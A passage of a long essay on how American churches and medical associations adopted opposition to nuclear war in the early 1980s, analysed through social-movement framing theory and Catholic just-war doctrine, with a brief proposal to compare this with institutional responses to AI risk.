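# Why nuclear war fit the missions of churches and medical professions, and how AI risk compares

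## What churches and doctors did about nuclear war in the early 1980s

Between 1980 and 1983, most large religious bodies and several medical associations in the United States made preventing nuclear war part of their work. They issued teaching documents, passed resolutions and promoted public education on a subject that many of them had left to governments and defence specialists. Organisers still study how this happened. In its list of lessons for a renewed arms-control movement, the University of Notre Dame (2025) counted the religious community as an important strategic ally. One explanation is that nuclear war matched what these institutions already taught and did. If so, it matters whether the risks of artificial intelligence also fit their teaching and work.

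### The arms race and the freeze proposal

Détente, the easing of tension between the United States and the Soviet Union, was breaking down by the end of the 1970s. In late 1977 the Soviet Union began fielding the SS-20, a mobile missile. According to the Wilson Center, many in NATO saw it as a potential first-strike weapon. NATO responded on 12 December 1979 with its "dual-track" decision to place new American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate limits on such weapons. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan the same month, and the US Senate never ratified SALT II, the latest arms treaty between the superpowers. Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981 and championed a large nuclear build-up. The historian Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that some of Reagan's officials talked freely of fighting and winning a nuclear war.

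The main popular response was the nuclear freeze, a proposal that both superpowers halt the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, wrote it. Several peace groups were already calling for a moratorium by the United States alone, and in December 1979 Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree with them if they called for one by both sides. In Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* she explained that the goal had to be "simple, effective and bilateral" to involve people. Her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" appeared in April 1980. Three of the four groups that published it were religious peace organisations (the American Friends Service Committee, Clergy and Laity Concerned, and the Fellowship of Reconciliation), so religious activists were part of the campaign before the large denominations endorsed the freeze.

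Support for the nuclear freeze grew fast. In November 1980 the freeze won in 59 of the 62 western Massachusetts towns that voted on it. On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people marched in New York, and that autumn voters approved freeze measures in nine of the ten states that voted on them. Wittner reports that five polls in 1983 put average support at 72 percent, so a church that endorsed the freeze agreed with most Americans.

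*The Nuclear Freeze*, from the National Academies, attributes this growth to anxiety about relations with Moscow, the administration's remarks about surviving a nuclear war, its defence budget, its slowness to negotiate, and the proposal's plain wording. Reagan opposed a freeze, saying it would lock in the Soviet Union's "definite margin of superiority". The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* called the freeze a false answer to a real problem. The House rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202 in August 1982 and passed a heavily amended one in May 1983. The Senate voted that October to set aside a freeze amendment.

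### The doctors

Physicians' work on nuclear war began outside the established medical associations. A small group in Boston founded Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR) in 1961 to study the medical effects of nuclear weapons, but by the 1970s it was barely active. In *The origins of Physicians for Social Responsibility (PSR)*, Alexander (2013), one of the founders, credits its revival from 1978 chiefly to the physician Helen Caldicott, with help from older members.

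In 1980 Bernard Lown, PSR's first president, founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW) with the Soviet physician Yevgeniy Chazov and several others (Lee, Kellis and colleagues, 2025, *Why and How Should Physicians Mitigate Threats of Nuclear War?*). IPPNW held its first congress at Airlie, Virginia, in 1981. In June 1982 Soviet national television broadcast a full round-table discussion by IPPNW doctors on the medical consequences of nuclear war. According to IPPNW's *Studies, reports, other print resources (chronological)*, millions of Russians watched, and the American networks refused to show it. PSR became IPPNW's American affiliate in 1983–84, and IPPNW won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985.

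The established associations adopted the issue, meaning they formally decided to treat it as their own, but in more cautious terms. The American College of Physicians' *The Medical Consequences of Radiation Accidents and Nuclear War* (1982) quotes a December 1981 resolution in which the American Medical Association (AMA) committed only to education. It would help educate the federal government and prepare materials for doctors and the public on the medical consequences of nuclear war.

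On 16 April 1982 the College, a body of specialists in internal medicine, adopted its own paper, which went further. Two of the paper's three positions deal with radiation accidents, which had been under discussion since the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. In the third, the College concluded that prevention was the only reasonable medical response to nuclear weapons and urged the US government to keep talking to other governments about mutual disarmament.

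PSR claimed over 30,000 doctors and students as members in 1984, though that figure gives little indication of how many were active. *Still Holding Back*, from the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, describes a 1982 memo in which the editor of the AMA's journal warned his staff that tobacco, abortion and nuclear war were politically sensitive topics for the AMA's leadership. *Medical profession and nuclear war*, a social history published in the same journal in 1985, found that ambiguities of medical professionalism, including organised medicine's relations with government and the demands of daily practice, limited how far activism could go.

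State medical associations could also draw opposite policies from the same duty to patients. The Washington State Medical Association has had a policy since 1983 against supporting any activity that implies nuclear war is survivable. The California Medical Association resolved that year to help the state plan for the medical consequences of "limited or all-out nuclear war". The text of the California resolution comes from Fort Freedom's *California Medical Association on Nuclear War Preparedness* (1983), a page hostile to PSR, so its account of the motives deserves some caution.

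### The churches and synagogues

The best contemporary survey of the religious statements is *Religious Strategists* (Davidson 1983), written by a chaplain at the US Army War College. Davidson counted churches and synagogues representing more than 100 million Americans that had criticised nuclear weapons and American deterrence policy since 1980. That figure is the membership of the bodies that issued statements, and it doesn't measure how many members agreed with the statements or had read them.

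Protestant bodies spoke out early. The National Council of Churches, the main federation of the older Protestant denominations, had asked for a mutual halt in 1968. In 1981 the United Presbyterian Church urged the president and Congress to pledge that the United States would never again be the first to use nuclear weapons, and late that year the 36 chief executives of the American Baptist Churches called for eliminating the weapons. In April 1982 United Methodist bishops issued a letter to be read aloud in every congregation. The Lutheran Church in America and the American Lutheran Church backed a freeze the same year. The Church of the Brethren's *A Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* took its title almost word for word from Forsberg's paper.

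Jewish bodies issued fewer and shorter statements. In *Control of Nuclear Arms* (1981), the Union of American Hebrew Congregations, a federation of Reform synagogues, commended Reagan for favouring reductions in nuclear weapons but expressed alarm at the arms race. The next summer, the Central Conference of American Rabbis, a Reform body, endorsed a bilateral freeze and reduction in *Nuclear Arms Freeze* (1982). Early in 1983, the Synagogue Council of America, which represented the six major Jewish religious bodies, asked both superpowers to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In an undated paper, the American Jewish Committee also supported arms reductions but called adequate military strength essential to the defence of the United States and its allies, including Israel.

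The Catholic letter took longest and drew the most attention. After their general meeting of November 1980, the American bishops appointed a five-member committee to write on war and peace. One member was Thomas Gumbleton, a co-founder of the peace group Pax Christi USA (Pattison, 2022, *Bishops wrestled with possibility of nuclear annihilation in pastoral letter*). The committee sent the bishops drafts in June and November 1982. Reagan administration officials testified before the committee and responded publicly to each draft, and in January 1983 the Vatican called American and European bishops to Rome to discuss the text. The American bishops approved the letter, *The Challenge of Peace* (National Conference of Catholic Bishops, 1983), in Chicago on 3 May 1983 by 238 votes to 9. The House passed its nuclear freeze resolution the next day.

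Not every religious body joined in. Davidson found that the Lutheran Church–Missouri Synod had said very little, that most independent Protestant congregations were less critical of nuclear policy than the Catholic Church, and that the Moral Majority, the conservative movement led by the Baptist pastor Jerry Falwell, supported the government's policies. Several Southern Baptist leaders did endorse the freeze.

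### Opposing nuclear war, endorsing the freeze, rejecting deterrence

The institutions distinguished between opposing nuclear war, endorsing the freeze, and rejecting deterrence. Opposing nuclear war committed them to almost nothing. Even Reagan told those who protested against nuclear war, "I'm with you," in April 1982. Endorsing the freeze meant backing a particular policy that the administration opposed. Rejecting deterrence, the prevention of an attack by threatening retaliation, went much further, because it meant saying that the United States should give up the threat even while the Soviet Union kept its missiles.

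Davidson's survey, together with the physicians' and bishops' own texts, allows a comparison.

| Body | On a freeze | On using or threatening to use nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| American College of Physicians | Did not mention it; urged talks on mutual disarmament | Passed no moral judgment on deterrence |
| Catholic bishops | Backed a bilateral halt, without tying it to any political initiative | Opposed first use; accepted deterrence on strict conditions |
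| Lutheran Church in America | Backed it | Questioned first-strike policies; did not reject all use |
| American Lutheran Church | Backed it | Called both use and threat immoral, yet held deterrence necessary for the time being |
| American Baptist Churches | Backed it | Executives saw no justification for any use |
| United Presbyterian Church | Backed it | Asked for a pledge of no first use |
| Moral Majority | Supported the administration, which opposed it | Supported the administration's nuclear policies |

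The churches' positions were more cautious than the protest's reputation would suggest. Davidson observes that the churches did not call for unilateral nuclear disarmament and that they accepted the need to possess the weapons for now. Some individuals went further. Bishop Hunthausen, a leading Catholic voice in the peace movement, welcomed the second draft of the bishops' letter and regretted only that it did not call for the United States to disarm immediately and alone. On the other side, an editorial in the evangelical magazine Christianity Today (1983) argued that nobody could coherently threaten retaliation while believing it wrong to retaliate, since an opponent would soon recognise the bluff. The editors favoured keeping the threat and being willing to carry it out.

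Wittner includes the Roman Catholic Church among the bodies that supported the freeze. He has a case on substance, because the bishops asked for a halt to testing, production and deployment in nearly Forsberg's words. But they kept their distance from the campaign, writing that their recommendation was "not to be identified with any specific political initiative". Wittner's examples of health bodies that endorsed the freeze include the American Nurses Association, the American Public Health Association and the American Pediatric Society, but not the AMA or the College of Physicians. So the largest doctors' organizations seem to have stopped at prevention and education, while most of the large churches went on to support the freeze, and hardly any large institution rejected deterrence outright.

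### The claim, and the case of AI

The claim under examination is that churches and medical bodies took up nuclear war easily because it fitted missions they already had. It rests on five premises:

1. Doctrine. Churches already taught just-war doctrine, a body of moral tests for when war may be fought and by what means. Christians and Jews also had a tradition of stewardship, the belief that humans hold the created world in trust from God and may not destroy it.
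2. Prevention. Doctors already accepted a duty of primary prevention, which means stopping a disease or injury from occurring, as opposed to treating it.
3. Universality. A nuclear war threatened everyone, so no congregation or profession could regard it as somebody else's problem.
4. Imagery. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what the weapons do to a city and the people in it.
5. Low cost. Opposition asked little of most members. Soldiers were an exception: when Davidson briefed the Army staff on the bishops' letter, what worried them most was whether Catholic soldiers would still follow nuclear orders.

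Very little on this list was new in 1980, so fit with their missions cannot by itself explain why churches and doctors acted when they did. *Churches and nuclear deterrence*, a 1983 article in *Foreign Affairs*, attributed the churches' change of attitude to the end of American strategic superiority and to alarm at the Reagan administration. Medicine still has a duty of prevention, yet Lee and colleagues hold that most physicians today do not see reducing the threat of nuclear war as part of their professional duties. Fit may well have made it easier for churches and doctors to take up the issue once events had raised the alarm, a weaker claim than the original but probably a more defensible one.

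The same five premises can be applied to a newer danger, AI risk. Here the term means the risk of catastrophic harm from frontier AI, through misuse or loss of human control. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. AI risk is more abstract than a city burning after a nuclear attack, and experts dispute it more. Many people in churches and clinics may also come to depend on the technology for their living. The open questions are how many of the premises AI risk meets and whether an institution needs all of them before it will act.

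## What it means for a cause to fit an institution

Sociologists of protest have a theory about why some causes win people over and others don't. They built it to explain why individuals join movements, so it needs some adjusting before it can explain a vote by bishops or a medical association's resolution. The theory starts from the frame, an account of what is wrong, who or what is to blame, and what should be done. Frame alignment means linking a movement's frame to the beliefs, values and interests its audience already has. Resonance is how strongly a frame convinces its audience and moves it to act. In these terms, a cause fits an institution to the extent that the institution's teaching and work already supply the parts of the movement's frame.

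### Four kinds of alignment

The idea of frame alignment comes from *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation* (Snow, Rochford and colleagues, 1986), which drew on fieldwork in the peace movement, two religious movements and neighbourhood movements. Because the theory is based partly on the peace movement, it is an obvious one to apply to protest against nuclear weapons, but that protest can't be a fully independent test of it.

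They described four processes: bridging, amplification, extension and transformation. The responses of churches and medical bodies to nuclear war include examples of all four, although none of these bodies used these terms and some examples could fit more than one process. The definitions here follow *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (2000), a later review by two of the original authors, Benford and Snow.

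Bridging links frames that already agree but have no organisational connection. The Church of the Brethren had opposed war for more than two centuries before anyone proposed a nuclear freeze. When it borrowed the title of Forsberg's paper for its own statement, it connected that opposition to the freeze campaign without either side having to change its views.

Amplification clarifies or strengthens a value that the audience already holds. Nearly every doctor in 1982 would have agreed that prevention is better than cure, and the American College of Physicians built its position on nuclear weapons around this belief.

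Extension widens a frame to include other things the audience is likely to care about. The Catholic bishops did this in 1983 when they condemned the arms race as, among other things, an act of aggression against the poor. That argument could appeal to a parish that ran a soup kitchen but had no interest in missiles. However, Benford and Snow cite studies in which extension set off quarrels within movements over ideological purity and turf.

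Transformation replaces an old understanding with a new one. Doctors ordinarily regard preparing for mass casualties as part of their job. The Washington State Medical Association reversed this view when it refused to back anything implying that a nuclear war was survivable. Individual believers went further than the official bodies. Nepstad's *Religion and War Resistance in the Plowshares Movement* quotes Sister Gilbert, who took part in a protest against nuclear weapons and held that any such weapon was a crime of genocide "even by its very existence", whatever the law allowed. A Catholic who saw the arsenal as lawful defence would have had to rethink the question from the beginning to agree with her.

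The four processes differ in how much the audience has to change its views, from almost not at all in bridging to a great deal in transformation. So to claim that churches and doctors took up nuclear war easily is to claim that they did so mostly through bridging and amplification. Where an institution had to transform its view of something, the cause fit poorly, even if the institution eventually adopted it.

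### Diagnosis, remedy and motive

In 1988, Snow and Benford set out three tasks for organisers who construct a frame. They must diagnose the problem, including who or what caused it, propose a remedy, and supply a motive for acting. *Soc 924*, a course reading list by the sociologist Pamela Oliver, traces this scheme to a 1973 textbook by John Wilson.

People can agree that a problem is grave and still disagree about its cause. Benford studied nuclear disarmament groups in the 1980s and found that they often fought bitterly over what to blame. Some blamed a general decline in morality, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism or an outdated system of states. Others blamed the United States, the Soviet Union or both.

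How people diagnose a problem tends to narrow the remedies they consider reasonable. The freeze seems to have been a partial exception. People who blamed Moscow and people who blamed runaway technology could all support a halt on both sides, which may be partly why such different churches endorsed it. Institutions differed more over the remedy than over how terrible nuclear war would be.

Benford's 1993 study of motives came from four years of fieldwork among nuclear disarmament activists. He identified four "vocabularies of motive", or kinds of reason that activists gave one another for taking part:

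- severity: how bad the danger was
- urgency: how soon people had to act
- efficacy: whether acting would do any good
- propriety: whether acting was a duty

The more the activists dwelt on how terrible and how close nuclear war was, the less they felt able to prevent it. They got around this by talking more about duty.

Churches and medical bodies already had well-developed ways of talking about duty. A priest can tell a congregation to do right without promising that they will succeed, and a doctor does not abandon a patient because the odds are poor. This may have made them particularly useful to a movement whose members often doubted that they could win. Someone who looks only at doctrine about war could easily miss this kind of fit.

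### What makes a frame resonate

Snow and Benford also proposed several tests of whether a frame will resonate. Four of them matter most here.

Empirical credibility means that people can point to something in the world as evidence for the frame. For nuclear war, they could point to Hiroshima. The claim does not have to be true. Benford and Snow give the example of Heaven's Gate, a sect whose members killed themselves in the belief that a spacecraft behind a comet would take them to heaven. The evidence was credible to them and to hardly anyone else. Whether nuclear war or AI risk passes this test therefore depends on the audience, and passing it does not establish how large the danger is.

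The test of experience is whether the frame matches the everyday lives of the people it is meant to move. Nuclear war seems weak on this test, since almost no American churchgoer had been near a nuclear explosion, and treating burns brought doctors only a little closer to the subject. If institutions adopted the cause anyway, either this test matters less for institutions than for individuals, or strength on the other tests can make up for weakness on this one.

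The frame should also fit the audience's stories, meaning the myths, histories and assumptions people use to make sense of events. The same idea can fit in one place but not in another. *Soc 924* lists a 2003 study by Ferree of abortion debates in the United States and Germany, in which feminist ideas that resonated in one country counted as radical in the other.

The fourth test, centrality, is how important the relevant beliefs are to the audience compared with its other concerns. A few studies appeared to support it by 2000, but Benford and Snow knew of none that had directly tested how much centrality matters.

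A frame's success also depends on the standing and consistency of the people who present it. To make their claims more believable, peace groups had former members of the defence establishment, such as Admiral Eugene Carroll and Daniel Ellsberg, speak to crowds and reporters. Bishops and physicians had standing too, though not in military matters. If the theory is right, the American Lutheran Church should have lost some support through inconsistency, because it called a threat immoral but accepted it for the time being.

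### The evidence from protesters

For a long time the evidence came mostly from case studies of single movements. Ketelaars, in *What Strikes the Responsive Chord?* (2016), compared 29 street demonstrations held in Belgium, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom between 2009 and 2012. She and two colleagues split the organisers' leaflets into 583 claims about the problem, the culprit or the remedy. Coders then checked which claims appeared in 5,495 demonstrators' own explanations of why they had come, whom they blamed and what should be done.

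After adjusting for other differences, Ketelaars estimated that 13 percent of demonstrators repeated a claim that touched on daily life, compared with 7 percent for other claims. Demonstrators were also more likely to repeat the organisers' blame when its target was specific. When the organisers blamed a named person, party or organisation, 35 percent of demonstrators did the same, compared with 22 percent for a general group such as "banks" and 13 percent for an abstract cause such as "the economic system".

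Two Dutch student protests against the same education cuts, with largely the same organisers, show the difference on a small scale. In Amsterdam in 2010, the organisers talked mainly about the knowledge economy. In The Hague eight months later, they talked more about students' chances for personal development and named the responsible state secretary. The average claim resonated with 8.7 percent of protesters in Amsterdam and 12.5 percent in The Hague. Claims about who was to blame resonated almost equally, with 22 and 24 percent, so the two protests are better evidence for the point about daily life than for the point about targets.

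The subject of a protest limits what its organisers can do. About 61 percent of the claims in anti-austerity leaflets touched on daily life, compared with only 18 percent in environmental leaflets, on topics like climate change and nuclear energy. Nuclear war was probably closer to the environmental topics in this respect, and AI risk probably is too. But the freeze had the advantage of being a simple proposal, as Forsberg insisted it should be. Demonstrators repeated the main slogans far more often than secondary claims (49 percent against 13), and longer leaflets diluted the effect of each claim, although people may remember a slogan just because it is printed in large letters.

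These results have limits, most of which Ketelaars points out herself. She surveyed only people who attended demonstrations that had more or less succeeded, so she could not show why other campaigns fail. She also could not tell whether the organisers had persuaded the demonstrators or whether they had already agreed. About half of the demonstrators' written statements matched nothing in the leaflets.

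A later study, *Linking consensus to action* (De Vydt and Ketelaars, 2020), dealt with some of these problems by surveying supporters of a Belgian protest coalition before a march in Brussels in March 2016 and asking them afterwards whether they had gone. The 2,646 respondents included many who stayed at home. Supporters who echoed none of the organisers' claims had a 34 percent chance of intending to march, and those who echoed five or more had a 50 percent chance. Alignment with the organisers' claims affected attendance only through this intention. De Vydt and Ketelaars call the effect surprisingly small. However, everyone in the sample had already signed the coalition's declaration, so the study could not measure what had made them supporters.

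Being asked to come mattered much more. When De Vydt and Ketelaars left it out of their statistical model, the model lost about twelve times as much explanatory power as when they left out alignment. This suggests that churches and medical societies helped the peace movement because their members knew and invited one another. A movement can benefit from such ties even if the institution's teaching has little to do with its cause.

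Evidence from organisations is thinner and mixed. Ketelaars describes research by McCammon on American campaigns for women's suffrage. Arguing that women would bring special womanly skills to public life made a state more likely to have a suffrage association. Arguing that women were citizens just like men did not, which McCammon attributes to that argument's challenge to the beliefs of the time. By contrast, Benford and Snow report a study of the civil rights movement by Valocchi, who found that the "rights" frame prevailed within the movement because of who controlled funding and whom political elites favoured or repressed, not because of cultural fit.

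### The circularity objection

In the best-known criticism, *An Insider's Critique of the Social Movement Framing Perspective*, Benford (1997) complained that scholars "tend to work backward from successful mobilization" to the frames the activists had used, and then assume that the frames caused the success. They rarely studied frames that had failed. A frame's resonance can't explain a movement's success if that success is the only evidence that the frame resonated.

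The claim that nuclear war fit the churches' mission is open to this objection. Knowing that the Catholic bishops wrote a letter, we look through Catholic teaching for something that suits it and find just-war doctrine. If the bishops had instead endorsed the government's nuclear build-up, a historian could have found support for that too, since the same tradition allows a state to defend its people.

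Benford also complained that researchers mostly interview leaders and read what leaders publish, so they learn little about the rank and file. A church resolution shows what the church's leaders could agree on, but perhaps nothing about its ordinary members. He also thought that he and his colleagues had written about activists as if they had no emotions. Fear of nuclear war was widespread in 1982, and an account that discusses only doctrine will tend to leave it out.

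Oliver and Johnston argue in *What a Good Idea! Ideologies and Frames in Social Movement Research* (2000) that sociologists had also been confusing frames with ideologies. They define an ideology as a coherent system of ideas that joins a theory of society to values and to rules about what people should do. A frame is much less elaborate. In their example of abortion, Catholic opposition in the 1960s rested on a body of doctrine about sexuality and killing. Many physicians supported reform because they saw themselves as the proper judges of medical necessity, which is different from supporting abortion on demand. Later both sides framed their case in terms of rights, either of the fetus or of the woman, although their ideologies were opposed.

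Oliver and Johnston also object that frame theory makes the spread of political ideas look like marketing, with leaders spinning an issue to suit what people already believe. They accept that this happens, but they think the theory leaves out reasoning and education. The objection seems right for the bishops, who spent more than two years on drafts and hearings. It is also a reason to look for fit in an institution's teaching, which exists apart from any campaign, rather than in a frame, which can change with the audience. If a peace group puts the freeze into religious language, we learn something about the group, but we still need to know whether the church's teaching supported the proposal beforehand.

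### From a person to an institution

An institution decides through committees, drafts and votes, while a person who joins a march decides alone. This changes what fit means in at least three ways. First, far fewer people need convincing than the institution represents. Fewer than 250 bishops voted on the 1983 letter, in the name of a church with tens of millions of American members. Second, the written record matters more, because a church has to reconcile a new statement with its old ones, while a person can quietly change her mind. Third, leaders can keep a subject off the agenda, as the AMA's leaders seem to have done with some subjects they found politically sensitive.

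Adoption by an institution is also a different outcome from participation by individuals. A medical association can pass a resolution without any of its members marching, or vice versa, so the results from Belgium and the Netherlands are only indirect evidence about institutions. The four tests still apply, but each needs a different kind of evidence.

| Test | Question for a person | Evidence of fit in an institution | Evidence against |
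|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical credibility | What can I point to that bears this out? | Facts that its own committees and expert witnesses accepted | Witnesses who disagreed about the basic facts |
| Match with experience | Does this touch my life? | Work that its members already did, such as treating burns or counselling soldiers | A subject outside all of that work |
| Fit with stories | Does this sound like what I was brought up on? | Scripture, precedent or professional history that it already used | Language that it had to invent or borrow |
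| Centrality | How much do I care about the beliefs involved? | Teaching that it treated as binding and had acted on at some cost | Teaching that it seldom applied |

This evidence answers the circularity objection only if it is independent of the outcome. The simplest safeguard is to use doctrine that predates the campaign and so cannot have been written to suit it. For example, the National Council of Churches' 1968 request for a mutual halt did not draw on Forsberg's wording.

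The teaching must also be specific enough to rule something out, because churches have written so much over the centuries that a committee could find an old text to support almost any position. Doctors' duty to their patients proved too general in 1983, when medical associations in Washington and California drew opposite policies from it. The just-war rule of discrimination, which forbids deliberate attacks on civilians, is more specific. It plainly rules out destroying a city in order to kill its inhabitants.

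Drafts and minutes may also show whether the people who made the decision argued from the teaching or added it to support a conclusion they had already reached. A final document can't show this, because any competent author will cite the institution's principles either way.

The Lutheran Church–Missouri Synod said very little about nuclear weapons, though it accepts the same sixteenth-century confessions as the two Lutheran churches that backed the freeze. Shared Lutheran doctrine therefore can't explain why those two supported it. A defender of the theory could fairly reply that the Missouri Synod had a stricter view of how far a church should go into politics, but then one has to count that view as part of the church's mission before looking at the result. Even when a cause fits an institution's mission well, political events remain a rival explanation for the timing of its support.

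AI risk allows a stricter test in one respect. Where a church or medical body has not yet taken a position, one can judge the fit before seeing what it does. If bodies with old, specific and frequently applied teaching on the matter are no more likely to act than bodies without it, the claim about fit is probably wrong.

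## Just-war doctrine and nuclear weapons

Just-war doctrine is a good test of the claim that the issue of nuclear war fit the churches' missions, because the doctrine was old, specific and in regular use before the freeze campaign began. Its central idea goes back to Augustine in the early fifth century. In 1965 the Second Vatican Council, an assembly of the world's Catholic bishops, used it to condemn the destruction of whole cities in war. The American Catholic bishops applied it to nuclear weapons in great detail in their letter *The Challenge of Peace*, which shows how far they could rely on the doctrine before having to add to it.

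### The tests

Augustine thought that war came from sin but could sometimes restrain it. Christians should harm nobody, yet when someone attacks the innocent, love for the victims may require stopping the attacker by force. The doctrine therefore begins with a presumption against war and asks what could override it. The National Conference of Catholic Bishops listed seven tests for going to war:

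- Just cause: there must be a real and certain danger, such as an attack on innocent people.
- Competent authority: the decision belongs to those responsible for public order and not to private groups.
- Comparative justice: the rights at stake must be important enough to justify killing, and neither side may assume that it is wholly in the right.
- Right intention: a government may fight only for the just cause itself and must seek peace and reconciliation.
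- Last resort: every peaceful alternative must have failed.
- Probability of success: a government may not begin a futile war, though defending key values against great odds is sometimes justified.
- Proportionality: the expected harm of the war must not exceed the good sought.

Two tests apply to conduct once a war has begun:

- Discrimination: nobody may deliberately attack civilians.
- Proportionality: the harm expected from each act of war must not exceed the good that it is likely to do.

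A country can pass the first seven tests and still fight unjustly. If the Soviet Union had attacked the United States or its allies, few Americans would have doubted that their country had a just cause, so most of the bishops' argument about nuclear weapons depends on the two tests for conduct.

### From the tests to the weapons

The easiest case to judge is an attack meant to destroy a city, which violates the principle of discrimination whatever the weapon. The bishops admitted that the line between soldiers and civilians can be hard to draw in a modern economy, but they thought no reasonable definition of a combatant could cover schoolchildren, hospital patients, farmers or the average factory worker. They applied the rule to retaliation too, so destroying Soviet cities would be wrong even if American cities had been destroyed first. Because the aim itself is wrong, this judgment does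 not depend on a forecast of how a war would go.

Archbishop Philip Hannan of New Orleans, who had been a chaplain to paratroopers in the Second World War, thought this kind of argument led to unacceptable conclusions. According to Christianity Today's *Catholic Bishops Say “No” to Nuclear Arms*, he told the other bishops that on such principles the Allies would never have attacked German cities and the Nazis would have won. He was right that the principles ruled out such attacks, at least for raids meant to burn down residential districts, and the bishops wrote of the wartime fire-bombing with horror. Whether the Nazis would have won is a question of military history, but even if they would have, someone who accepts the principles has to say that the Allies should have looked for another way to win.

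Military targets in or near a city are harder to judge. In January 1983 William Clark, Reagan's national security adviser, assured the bishops in writing that the United States did not target Soviet civilians "as such". It aimed at the Soviet armed forces and the industry that supplied them. But he would not promise to spare military sites inside cities, because the Soviet Union might then move more of its forces there.

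The bishops accepted that this met the test of discrimination, at least in principle, and turned to proportionality. They said they had been told that the American nuclear war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan, identified 60 "military" targets within Moscow and 40,000 in the whole Soviet Union. They cited published work by Solly Zuckerman, Desmond Ball and Thomas Powers for these numbers, which are counts of identified targets, not of warheads or of places that the United States would actually have struck.

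Suppose a planner aims only at the 60 sites in Moscow and hopes no civilian will die. The plan satisfies the principle of discrimination, because civilians are not the target. But about eight million people lived in the city, and the blast, fire and fallout would spread beyond the military sites. The planner therefore has to weigh civilian deaths, which he foresees but does not intend, against the good done by destroying the sites. He also has to consider the other places on the list, since the United States would hardly have attacked only Moscow.

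Administration officials conceded most of this to the bishops. They agreed that in a substantial exchange, deaths from attacks on "military" targets would be almost indistinguishable from deaths in direct attacks on civilians. The bishops concluded that such strikes could be disproportionate even when they were not intentionally indiscriminate. This conclusion doesn't depend on the exact number of military targets. It would hold if Moscow had 30, or the whole country 20,000, as long as the targets stood among people's homes.

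The bishops doubted that a government could keep a nuclear war small enough to avoid the problem, even if it began by using a few small weapons against isolated forces. They asked whether leaders would know what was happening and could make precise decisions under pressure, and whether commanders could keep to their selected targets amid the destruction. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, had written in 1978 that the odds were high that both sides would lose control. The bishops put the burden of proof on anyone who claimed that a nuclear war could stay limited. But they called the policy debate inconclusive and did not condemn every limited act of retaliation.

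The bishops were firmer about first use. NATO had long planned to use nuclear weapons if it was losing a conventional war in Europe. The bishops argued that using even a few would probably lead to escalation, which would mean mass destruction, and that no political aim could justify the risk. They saw no situation in which it would be right to start a nuclear war on any scale. They urged NATO to move rapidly to a policy of no first use while developing an adequate non-nuclear defence, which they accepted would take time.

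This conclusion rests on a forecast, unlike the condemnation of attacks on cities. The bishops acknowledged the difference and cited "no first use" as an example of a judgment about which people of good will could disagree.

### May one threaten what one may not do?

Deterrence is the hard case because nobody dies when it works. The bishops asked, "May a nation threaten what it may never do?" In Catholic moral teaching, it is wrong to intend an evil act, even if the occasion for it never comes. So a government that threatens to destroy Moscow and means it has already done wrong. If it is bluffing, the threat protects it only while the other side is unsure whether it would act.

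In Crisis Magazine's *The Apostolic Mission of Catholic Bishops in the Political Order*, the theologian J. Brian Benestad recounts the U.S. Catholic bishops' earlier statements on nuclear weapons. In 1976 they taught that it was wrong even to threaten an attack on civilians as part of a deterrence strategy. In 1979 Cardinal John Krol of Philadelphia told the Senate that the bishops could tolerate possession of nuclear weapons as the lesser of two evils while negotiations to eliminate them continued. If the hope of negotiation disappeared, he said, the Church would almost certainly have to condemn possession as well.

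In June 1982 Pope John Paul II told the United Nations that deterrence could still be "morally acceptable" as a step towards disarmament. Krol respectfully suggested that "tolerable" would be more precise. The difference matters because people tolerate things they believe are wrong.

The final letter gave deterrence a "strictly conditioned moral acceptance". The bishops ruled out any intention to kill the innocent and set three further conditions:

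- Deterrence may serve only to prevent others from using nuclear weapons, so a government may not plan to fight a long nuclear war or to prevail in one.
- A force sufficient to deter is enough, and a government may not seek superiority.
- Deterrence must be a step towards disarmament, so each new weapon or change of strategy has to pass the question of whether it makes disarmament more or less likely.

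These conditions led the bishops to oppose some weapons. For example, they opposed adding missiles that were easy for an enemy to destroy but could destroy the enemy's protected missiles, because such missiles seemed useful mainly for striking first. In a note, they added that several experts would put two new American missiles, the MX and the Pershing II, in this class.

The Episcopal Church had taken a similar position on deterrence in 1982, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anti-Nuclear Stand Creates Heat for Cleric*. A later paper, *Reconsidering the Morality of Deterrence*, describes the Catholic position as reluctant deference to the prevailing belief that national security depended on deterrence and that there was no workable alternative. That description seems fair. The just-war tests alone point towards condemnation, but the bishops held back because of the pope's statement and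 their fear of what would happen without deterrence.

### Hearings, drafts and a vote

Between July 1981 and July 1982 the drafting committee held fourteen meetings to hear witnesses it had chosen to represent a range of technical and theological opinion. They included the former defence secretaries Brown and James Schlesinger; Paul Ramsey, a Methodist scholar of just-war doctrine; and Gene Sharp, who studied non-violent resistance. In November 1982 nearly three hundred bishops discussed the second draft for four days. According to Christianity Today, national defence policy drew the most heated debate.

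Outsiders did get changes to the letter. The administration obtained statements that it was interested in arms control and opposed targeting civilians. The pope asked the committee to distinguish authoritative teaching from its practical application. In the third draft, released in April 1983, the committee changed its call for governments to "halt" nuclear weapons to a call to "curb" them. The bishops restored "halt" at their final meeting, then approved the letter with only nine votes against.

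This history helps to answer the suspicion that churches found religious reasons for a conclusion they had already reached. One of the bishops' main factual questions to the government was whether it intended to strike civilian centres. They needed the answer to apply the rule of discrimination, but would have had little reason to ask if they had only wanted to put the freeze into religious language. The bishops had also repeated the Vatican Council's condemnation of attacks on cities in their 1968 teaching, and their statements of 1976 and 1979 came before Forsberg published her freeze proposal.

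People and events may still explain the timing of the letter, but the doctrine is a better explanation of what the bishops wrote.

### Did the letter weaken deterrence?

Many of the letter's critics were Catholics who accepted just-war doctrine but thought the bishops had misapplied it. The best known, the lay theologian Michael Novak, drafted a rival statement for a group of Catholics. Crisis Magazine published it before the final vote as *A Letter from Catholic Clergy and Laity*. Novak's group pointed out that a government can explode nuclear weapons or use them to intimidate a country that has none. Anyone who thinks only about explosions will overlook the injustice a government could do through intimidation.

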